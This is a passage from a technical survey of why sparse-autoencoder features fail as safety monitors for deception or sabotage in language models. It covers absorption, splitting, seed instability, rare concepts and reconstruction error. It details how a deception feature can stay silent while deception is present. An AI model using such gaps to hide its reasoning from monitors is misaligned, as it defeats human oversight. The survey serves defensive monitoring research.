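To find out whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated features one at a time and measured how far each ablation lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters. The effect was above 6 for feature 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other feature.

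That result alone could have another explanation. Feature 1085 represents the word "short", and removing the word would also remove its spelling. So the researchers took the S direction out of feature 1085 and ablated only what was left. This had no noticeable effect on the spelling, which showed that the model was relying on the small S component.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change which letter the model named as a word's first. They set the feature for the true first letter to zero and raised the feature for another letter to its usual level. The model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. If absorption is the cause, a developer who switches off a deception feature to make a model honest would leave the absorbed kinds of deception in place.

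### Counting absorbed tokens

A single word could be an exception, so Chanin and colleagues designed a metric to count such cases. For each letter, they use k-sparse probes to find the main feature, or several if the letter has split across features. Then they collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main features activate, sampling 200 at random if there are more. For each of these tokens, they estimate the effect of ablating each active feature with integrated gradients, an approximation that is faster than running every ablation.

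A token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect meets two conditions. The cosine between its direction and the probe's must be above 0.025, and its effect must exceed the runner-up's by at least 1.0. The metric is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The researchers chose both thresholds by looking at examples, but they report that the results barely depend on the exact values. Absorbing features typically have a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15, and any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well.

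They applied the metric to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. They also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including Top-K SAEs for Llama. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The rate varied a lot from letter to letter but followed no obvious pattern across layers.

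Chanin and colleagues think the metric undercounts absorption. It requires one dominant absorbing feature, so it misses tokens on which two or three features jointly represent the general concept. It also requires the main features not to fire at all, so it misses tokens on which they fire too weakly to be useful. The researchers accepted a conservative count because they wanted to prove that absorption exists.

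The metric also can't detect absorption after layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B. At around layer 18, the model copies the first-letter information from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer. After that, ablating a feature at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the feature has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in the later layers. They suggest replacing the ablation with a simpler test that measures what share of the activation's projection onto the probe direction comes from the candidate feature. This test works at any layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature's contribution.

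### Width and sparsity

Zhang and colleagues used that simpler test on their 36 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a token as absorbed if another feature supplied at least 40% of the reading while the main features were silent. Averaged over the alphabet, the absorption rate was 22% to 32% in Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features and an L0 of 20 to 40. It was at most 2.4% in all Top-K SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in the SAEs that use a plain ReLU.

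A high L0 does not necessarily solve the problem. For some of the Top-K SAEs, the researchers also measured how the main feature for a letter behaves. They call a feature narrower if at least half of the tokens it fires on start with that letter.

| | 4,000 features, L0 40 | 65,000 features, L0 40 | 65,000 features, L0 160 | 65,000 features, L0 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a letter's tokens on which only a narrower feature fires | 2% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
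| Chance that the main feature fires when a narrower one does | 65% | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Precision of the main feature | 58% | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| F1 of the main feature | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The first two columns have the same L0, but the larger dictionary has far more absorption. As L0 rises in the larger dictionary, absorption disappears, but precision falls too. At an L0 of 640, the main feature for one letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. A deception feature like that would rarely miss deception, but it would fire on so much else that its firing would be very weak evidence of deception. Chanin and colleagues saw the same trade-off across Gemma Scope, where letter features had high precision and low coverage in sparse SAEs, and low precision and high coverage in dense ones. No SAE did as well as the linear probe.

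The low absorption rates for ReLU SAEs call for similar caution. In those with an L0 below about 50, the main features fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens. The absorption rate was low because these SAEs had no proper feature for the letter, and no other feature had taken over the tokens the main ones missed. An SAE can therefore have both a low absorption rate and very poor coverage, so a safety case that reports the rate should also report coverage.

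In Top-K SAEs, a feature often stays silent despite having a positive encoder value, because other features have higher values. At $K = 20$, the main feature's encoder value was positive on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a narrower feature fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. A monitor could in principle read the encoder values before the Top-K cutoff, but the main feature usually ranked far below it. At $K = 80$ or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a monitor sensitive enough to detect it might raise alarms constantly.

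### Which features take over

In the derivation with $p$ and $c$, the absorbing feature represents a special case of the general concept. This is rare in real SAEs. Zhang and colleagues identified 7,067 absorbing features, and none of them fired mostly on tokens where the main feature also fires. About half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the right letter.

In a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 features, the main feature for the letter S fires roughly when there is an S near the start of a token. It missed 682 of the S tokens in the test set, and other features had absorbed 486 of these. One feature, which responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, accounted for 306 of the absorbed tokens. It fires on "stasis" but also on "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. Neither concept contains the other, so this is the overlapping case from the table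 with $a$ and $t$. An auditor who searches only for special kinds of deception could therefore overlook the features that matter, which may look like features for test results, invoices or customer complaints.

There may also be many absorbing features. In the Top-K SAE with 65,000 features and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most stood for particular words or stems, often along with translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Adding all 79 to the alarm would make it much less precise, because about half of what they respond to is unrelated to the letter.

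Absorption isn't the only reason a feature stays silent. Zhang and colleagues picked letter features that covered at least 70% of a letter's tokens, and absorption explained only 19% of the tokens these features missed across all 36 SAEs. Many of the other missed tokens were words in languages other than English, including Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-" or "men-". The model seems to represent the first letter of these words only weakly, which leaves little for any feature to detect. Absorption accounted for more of the misses, 50% to 71%, in the sparser Top-K SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features.

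### Firing weakly

In the derivation, both concepts always have strength 1, and the general feature is either on or off. Fixed strengths suit a merged feature because its direction fixes the ratio of $p$ to $c$. Real concepts vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of $p$ vary in their toy model, they found *partial absorption*, in which the general feature still fires but at a fraction of its usual value.

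| Strength of $p$ | Strength of $c$ | General feature | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

To rebuild $c$ at strength 1, the merged feature has to fire at about 1.27, which also adds about 0.78 of $p$. The general feature supplies the rest of $p$, which is 0.22 when $p$ has strength 1 and 0.12 when it has strength 0.9. When $p$ has strength 0.75, the general feature does not fire because the merged feature already supplies enough.

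A monitoring log that records every non-zero value would catch the cases in the second and third rows, but a monitor that ignores weak activations to avoid false alarms would miss them. If its threshold is set at half of the feature's usual value, partial absorption has the same effect as full absorption.

Chanin and colleagues also tested a case where $c$ occurred without $p$ 5% of the time, instead of never. The general feature then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present. That is still a usable signal, but it depends on the sparsity penalty. In a similar toy model, raising the penalty fourfold stopped the general feature from firing at all when both concepts were present.

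### From spelling to abstract concepts

Researchers study first letters because the right answer is always known, but the derivation does not depend on spelling. It requires only that two concepts often occur together and that the SAE's training favors using fewer features. Most concepts that interest people overlap with many others.

The best evidence beyond spelling comes from *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026). Dalili and Mahdavi extended the absorption test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For each family, they trained a probe on GPT-2 activations from ordinary text, then looked for tokens that the probe recognised but the family's main features missed. They tested three existing types of SAE, each with 24,576 features.

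At an L0 of 120, on 25% to 30% of the tokens that the probe recognised, the main features were completely silent and another feature supplied at least 40% of the reading. The same SAEs had rates of 21% to 35% for first letters. Dalili and Mahdavi also calculated a softer score that includes partial absorption, which was 46% to 55% for the concept families. So absorption seems about as common for countries and animals as for letters, at least in this model. The figures are rough, since one SAE type's rate of complete silence had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across three training runs.

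Their results do not fully agree with the earlier trend for sparsity. In two of the three SAE types, complete absorption of first letters became more common as L0 rose from 60 to 240, going from 15% to 28% in one of them. The model, layer and SAE types all differ from those of Chanin and colleagues, so it is hard to say which difference matters. But a developer can't assume that a denser SAE will have less absorption.

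Another recent result uses the same word for almost the opposite effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, speak of absorption when a general feature, such as "fruit", replaces the separate features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose $k$ kinds of fruit are present at once, each with a specific part of size $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single general feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is the cheaper choice when

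$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

In this case the general concept keeps its feature and the detail disappears, which would help a monitor that tracks deception in general. The researchers found a pattern that fits their theory in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model, using families of nouns from the WordNet dictionary. This is evidence that related concepts outside spelling also compete for features, but it doesn't show how often a general feature fails to activate.

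Weekdays and countries are lists of words, and a single token is usually enough to recognise a member. Deception is harder to recognise, because a deceptive sentence may contain no word that gives it away, and whether it is deceptive can depend on what the model knows. Deception also probably varies in strength more than list membership does, which would make partial absorption more likely than complete silence. The mechanism should still apply, but we can't use the rates for letters and countries to estimate how much of deception a given feature misses.

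### Searching without labels

Zhang and colleagues showed that the probe is optional. They counted the tokens of a letter on which a narrower feature fires and no main feature does. Across their Top-K SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the version that uses a probe. But all of these measurements still need someone to label which tokens belong to the concept, and labelling is the hard part for deception.

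In the derivation, absorption makes a feature's encoder and decoder point in different directions, which can be checked without labels. The general feature's encoder weights are $p - c$ while its decoder direction is $p$, and the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Without absorption it would be 1. The merged feature has the same mismatch. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might be used to detect absorption, but caution that an encoder and a decoder can differ for other reasons.

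Another approach is to compare features by their effects later in the model. Features 6510 and 1085 both affect whether the model identifies a word as starting with S, but they don't fire on the same word. A program could therefore search for pairs of features that have similar effects and never fire together. Researchers tried this on Gemma-2-2B by ablating features in one SAE and recording how features in a later layer's SAE changed.

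The method did not work well. The similarity scores formed no separate group of absorbed pairs, and convincing examples turned up at both ends of the range. Some of the pairs that the program selected had no visible connection. Others fired together once someone wrote a suitable prompt, though they had not in about a million earlier prompts. The program also selected pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which have similar effects and can never share a token, but involve no absorption. The method also misses cases where the later SAE has absorbed the same concept in the same way, because the two features then affect different features in that SAE and the pair looks unrelated.

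## Does a larger dictionary close the gap?

Splitting and absorption tend to get worse as a dictionary grows, but a small dictionary has no feature at all for many concepts. Templeton and colleagues saw both problems in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, the next largest had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake features, and the researchers found nothing similar near the corresponding place in the smallest.

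### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues, who also developed the meta-SAE, use a method called *SAE stitching* to tell new features from finer versions of old ones. They add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves.

A little algebra shows what the test measures. Let $e$ be the smaller SAE's reconstruction error on some input, and let the added feature fire with value $g$ along a direction $d$ of length one. The squared error becomes

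$$\|e - g\,d\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2g\,(d \cdot e) + g^2$$

The squared error falls only if $d \cdot e > g/2$, which means that the smaller SAE had left out more than half of what the new feature adds. If the smaller SAE had already reconstructed what the feature adds, $d \cdot e$ is close to zero and the squared error rises by about $g^2$, because the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Trying every combination of features would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues compare the decoder direction of each feature in the larger SAE with all the decoder directions in the smaller one. If the highest cosine similarity is below 0.7, they call the feature *novel*, and otherwise a *reconstruction* feature. In GPT-2 Small, novel features tended to lower the error and reconstruction features tended to raise it. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, they set the threshold at 0.4.

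Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. In the second smallest, 657 of the 1,536 features (about 43%) were novel compared with the smallest. The others, called reconstruction features, improved the smaller SAE only when they replaced similar old features. The researchers moved from 768 features to 12,288 in four steps by adding the novel features and then swapping in the others. Both changes lowered the error on average.

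One of the novel features fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Where this feature is active, the smallest SAE's mean squared error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rises on this text, but only about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The other novel features show a similar pattern on average.

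Novel features prove that the smaller SAE is incomplete. If the larger dictionary only divided old features more finely, adding any of its features to the smaller SAE would duplicate something and raise the reconstruction error. Novel features lower the error, so the smaller SAE's reconstruction must have lacked part of the activation. But the test cannot show that the larger dictionary is complete, because a still larger one might contain more novel features.

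A "novel" feature can also be related to the old concepts. In the invented example with forged invoices, the cosine between the forged-invoice feature and the deception feature is 0.48. Stitching would classify the forged-invoice feature as novel, even though it carries the deception concept on passage B. An auditor who compared directions to find the parts of a deception feature in a larger SAE could therefore miss the features that had absorbed it.

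### Rare concepts come last

Templeton and colleagues also tested how completely their features cover families of concepts. They gave the model a prompt that named a concept, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many areas, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. Results for chemical elements suggest that a concept's frequency in the training data affects whether it gets a feature. The SAE nearly always had a feature for elements that the data mentions often, but not for those it mentions rarely or never.

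To measure this, the researchers took 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each word occurred in a proxy for the SAE's training data. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, and this threshold was similar across categories. A feature counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

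| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features | Approximate frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features, about 80 times as many as in the largest SAE. If the share of dead features stayed the same, the dictionary would need nearly three billion features in total. Even if an SAE learned a feature for the concept, that feature would probably count as dead, since it would be unlikely to fire in 10 million tokens.

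A model's own plans for sabotage could easily be this rare in ordinary text, which supports Goldowsky-Dill's worry that an SAE might never learn a feature for them. It is unclear how much adding transcripts of harmful behaviour to the SAE's training data would help. Claude 3 Sonnet and its SAEs trained on very similar data, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two datasets determines whether a concept gets a feature.

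A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, features for false statements and for code review might together represent a false report about code. A developer who tracks a single deception feature would miss that combination.

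Larger dictionaries may also add fewer new concepts than their size suggests. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating features to concepts. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ features, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

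where $L_i$ is the loss on that concept and $N$ is the dictionary size. A concept that is simply present or absent needs one feature, and further features bring no benefit. If all concepts were like this, the SAE would learn the $N$ most frequent ones. But when a concept lies along a curve or surface, as years and temperatures seem to, more features can keep improving the fit. Another feature for a common concept of this kind may then reduce the loss more than the first feature for a rare concept.

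Suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $L_i(n)$ is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the dictionary size. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary 100 times as large covers about 29 times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single very common curved concept, 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

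Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. When they trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. If real concepts have that geometry, the problem may not arise.

### Can a lost concept come back?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are much more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, with only a few present at a time. Under this assumption, they prove that larger SAEs with a suitable L0 recover more of these features, starting with the most common.

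According to this theory, a general feature that disappears through splitting can return in a still larger dictionary. In the earlier example with commas and question marks, an SAE with room for only two features would learn one for each mark. With room for three and a high enough L0, it could also learn one for punctuation in general.

Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. One test concept was whether a text starts with the letter "a". For Google's gemini-embedding-2, the best feature for this concept had the following coverage on four groups of texts.

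| Dictionary size | Starts with "ah" | Starts with "ab" | Starts with "ap" | Starts with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

This is the best evidence that a larger dictionary can close the gap. However, the two smaller SAEs could use 32 active features per text, while the largest could use 128. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same limit as the largest, the drop in the middle disappeared. The loss seems to have come more from too low an L0 (the number of active features) than from dictionary size.

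That fits the greater absorption in sparse SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. But a high L0 also made the letter features in those SAEs very imprecise. Peng and colleagues saw no such trade-off. In their tests on prefixes, places and species, the average F1 was highest in the two largest SAEs. The models may explain the difference, since an embedding summarises a whole text, while a deception monitor would read activations token by token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing token-by-token activations next.

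Even if the theory holds there too, it gives little assurance for rare concepts. It guarantees recovery only for a feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. Simulated SAEs did better than the guarantee, but common features are still more likely to be recovered.

The researchers also checked whether features in smaller SAEs reappear in larger ones. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. This is more stability than the literature on splitting would suggest, but the other 30% or so had no match in at least one larger SAE.

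### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

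Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from different random seeds and found that only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a penalty on activity overlapped more than Top-K SAEs.

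Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. The least frequent features were also the least likely to reappear. A feature for sabotage might therefore be missing because the concept is rare, or appear with one seed and not another.

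Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar decoder direction. This is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, because it doesn't compare encoders and several features can share a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable share levelled off at around 8%, even with training on 10 billion tokens.

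Unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions. This is reassuring for most uses of an SAE, but less so for safety, because the effects were averaged over ordinary text, where a feature for sabotage should almost never fire.

The unstable features' directions also lay in much the same low-dimensional region in every run, but each SAE divided the region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 concepts shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but a feature within it reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. If deception lies in such a region, a monitor for the whole region would be more reproducible than one for a single feature.

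Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how stable features are across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. One reason is that a feature can have a convincing description without being stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the feature descriptions could still score well, but few features were stable.

### What makes two features the same?

The studies above mostly compare directions, but an inactivity claim depends on when a feature fires. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly *identifiable* if independent training runs on unlimited data produce both almost the same directions and almost the same feature values on every input, apart from the order and sign of the features.

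They prove that stable directions are not enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different features on some of the inputs. A small example with invented numbers shows how. Take an activation $(3, 1)$ and a dictionary with four directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. There are two ways to rebuild the activation exactly from two features:

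$$(3,1) = 3\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = 2.83\,\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} + 1.41\,\frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the tracked feature has direction $(1, 0)$, its activation is 3 with one encoder and 0 with the other. The dictionary, the number of active features and the reconstruction are the same for both encoders.

Nelson and colleagues also give conditions that nearly rule this out. Roughly, the reconstruction error must be low, the data must include varied combinations of features, and the features that occur together must be distinct enough that the SAE can't substitute one set for another. The last condition seems hard to meet for deception and its narrower kinds, since their directions overlap.

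Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that even with perfect reconstruction, two features can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. They therefore measure how much of one feature's activity corresponds to another's, instead of asking whether the two features are the same.

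Two SAEs for a tiny model trained on children's stories each had a feature that fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first feature's activity, measured as its average squared value, corresponded to the second feature, but only 55% of the second feature's activity corresponded to the first. A developer who switched from the second SAE to the first might think the feature was unchanged, although nearly half of its former activity now corresponds to other features.

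These figures apply only to the text used for the comparison, which was stories about families. In larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the least active features, which together made up 10% of the total, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between seeds. Good agreement on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of agreement on a feature that rarely fires.

Agreement across seeds seems to be a sign of quality. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated artificial activations from known concepts and found that SAEs whose features agreed more across seeds tended to recover the true concepts better. The correlation was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for feature values. As the number of concepts rose from 3,072 to 12,288, the average cosine between a Top-K SAE's features and the true directions fell from 0.98 to 0.18, even though all the concepts were equally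 common. Recovery was even harder when some concepts were more common than others.

But finding the same feature with different seeds doesn't show that it captures the whole concept. Absorption follows from the training objective, so it can recur with every seed. The feature for words starting with S would be perfectly stable even if it skipped "short" in all 96 runs.

### Choosing a size for the task

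Since no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, Leask and colleagues suggest trying several and choosing the one that works best for the task. They acknowledge that their methods don't show which size that is.

Trying several SAEs is sensible when someone can check the result. A researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour can test features from each SAE and keep the one that works. If the researcher instead wants to treat an inactive feature as evidence that deception is absent, the equivalent check is what share of labelled examples of deception the feature activates on. The best dictionary size may differ between kinds of deception, because a large dictionary can have a feature for a rare kind but miss part of the general concept.

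Searching many features also produces good matches by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, compared features with human labels for the images. Even for an untrained SAE, the matching scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. So a developer should choose the dictionary size and the feature on one set of examples and report coverage on another, as Peng and colleagues did with their letter features. Held-out examples keep chance matches from inflating the reported coverage, but they can't reveal a kind of deception that is missing from both sets.

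A developer could also train several SAEs and flag a passage when a deception feature fires in any of them. Suppose three such features each fire on 60% of deceptive passages. Together they would miss about 6% of the passages (0.4³) if their misses were independent, but 40% if absorption made all three miss the same ones. The true figure is probably in between, and flagging more passages would also produce more false positives.

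A developer who has only one SAE and claims that a feature stayed inactive should report the layer, dictionary size, L0, training data and seed, because changing any of them can change which feature fires. The developer should also retrain the SAE with a few other seeds and look for the tracked feature in each. If it has no counterpart, its inactivity is weak evidence about the model, since another equally good SAE would not have had that feature to monitor. If it does have counterparts, the developer can run all of these features on the same deployment logs and read the passages where only some of them fire. Those passages may include cases that the tracked feature misses, and the developer can find them without labels.

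## How much of a concept can hide in what the autoencoder fails to rebuild?

Every SAE, whatever its seed or size, has a reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, which none of its features represent. Papers usually report this error as a percentage, but it is a vector with as many entries as the activation, and it can point partly in the direction of deception. In the invented passage about forged invoices, the error accounted for 1.2 of the total deception reading of 4.3.

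A monitor that reads only SAE features misses the reconstruction error, but the language model can still use it. An SAE used for monitoring doesn't change the model's activations, so later layers receive the full activation, including the error.

### Variance and prediction loss

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It compares the SAE's squared error with the squared error of always guessing the average activation, $\bar{x}$:

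$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The other usual measure is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a website for browsing SAE features, lists both measures for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of about 80.

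| What the later layers receive | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original activation | 2.94 |
| SAE reconstruction | 3.05 |
| All zeros | 12.44 |

This SAE explains 75% of the variance, leaving 25% unexplained (its FVU). But its reconstruction scores 0.99 on a scale of how well the language model predicts text, where replacing the activation with zeros scores 0 and keeping the original scores 1. The scale is generous because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) put a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and got 0.982 on the same scale. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

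The two measures can also rank SAEs differently. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that raising L0 in SAEs for a small Qwen3 model hardly changed the variance explained, but generally improved the model's predictions. In *ReSAE* (2026), a new type of SAE explained less variance than the standard type, yet preserved predictions better when reconstructions replaced several layers at once. A low FVU therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE has kept what the model uses.

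### Errors in recent SAEs

With *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They list how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 features and about 34% for an SAE on the open model Qwen3-8B.

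The Qwen figure of 0.34 is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. FVU uses squared lengths, and 0.34 squared is about 0.12. However, FVU also divides by the variation around the average activation, which is smaller than the full squared length. If the average activation accounted for half of the squared length, the same error would give an FVU of about 0.24. A safety case that reports a reconstruction error should therefore include the formula.

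Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found a real example of inactive features while studying why language models judge the urgency of medical cases differently when they have to answer with a letter. Three medical features fired on the patient's description but were inactive at the token where the model picks its answer. The team's probes for urgency at that token used SAE features as input, so the probes could not detect anything in the reconstruction error. A tool that describes whole activations in words associated the token mainly with the multiple-choice format. That makes a hidden medical signal less likely, but the researchers leave open whether clinical representations they did not measure also differ.

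The error can be much larger if the SAE comes from a different version of the model. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven models, and for six of them the team trained the SAEs on the base model, before instruction tuning. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one of these SAEs explained only 50% of the variance in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B. An earlier check had given 82%, but it used activations from the wrong layer. Interventions on the selected features still worked in all 30 test cases. Intervening on features can evidently change behaviour even when the SAE misses half of the variance, so a successful intervention is poor evidence that the features capture the whole concept.

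For instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues train the SAEs further on those models' own chat responses. A developer who uses an SAE as a monitor should at least measure its reconstruction error on the deployed model and on real traffic.

### A predictable error

A large error would matter less if it were only noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the error has structure by trying to predict it. They used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped about the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

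A linear regression on the activation alone predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. A linear map predicted less of the error vector itself, between 15% and 72% of its variance depending on the SAE. This share was lower for SAEs with a larger dictionary or a higher L0.

Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but this shortening doesn't explain the result. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of activation space.

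They also compared Gemma Scope SAEs of different sizes on individual tokens. Multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant predicted the larger SAE's error on the same token well. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same text as smaller ones, though the error is somewhat lower. If a certain kind of deception occurs in text that a small SAE reconstructs badly, a larger SAE will probably reconstruct it badly too. Computing the size of the error requires no labels, so a monitoring log could record it at every token to show where an inactive feature is especially weak evidence that the concept is absent.

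### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

If $B$ is the best linear map from activations to errors, the error splits into two parts:

$$e = Bx + n$$

The first part, $Bx$, is the linear error, and the remainder, $n$, is the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues then looked at how each part changes with dictionary size and split the linear part further.

| Part of the error | Effect of a larger dictionary |
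|---|---|
| Absent features: concepts that have no feature yet | Shrinks as the SAE learns more features |
| Remaining linear error | Expected to persist at any size |
| Nonlinear error | Roughly constant in the middle layers at a fixed L0 |

An absent feature belongs to the linear part of the error. If the SAE has no feature for a concept with direction $y$, and $y$ barely overlaps with the other directions, the error contains the concept's strength times $y$. That strength is about $y \cdot x$, so a linear map can predict this part of the error from $x$.

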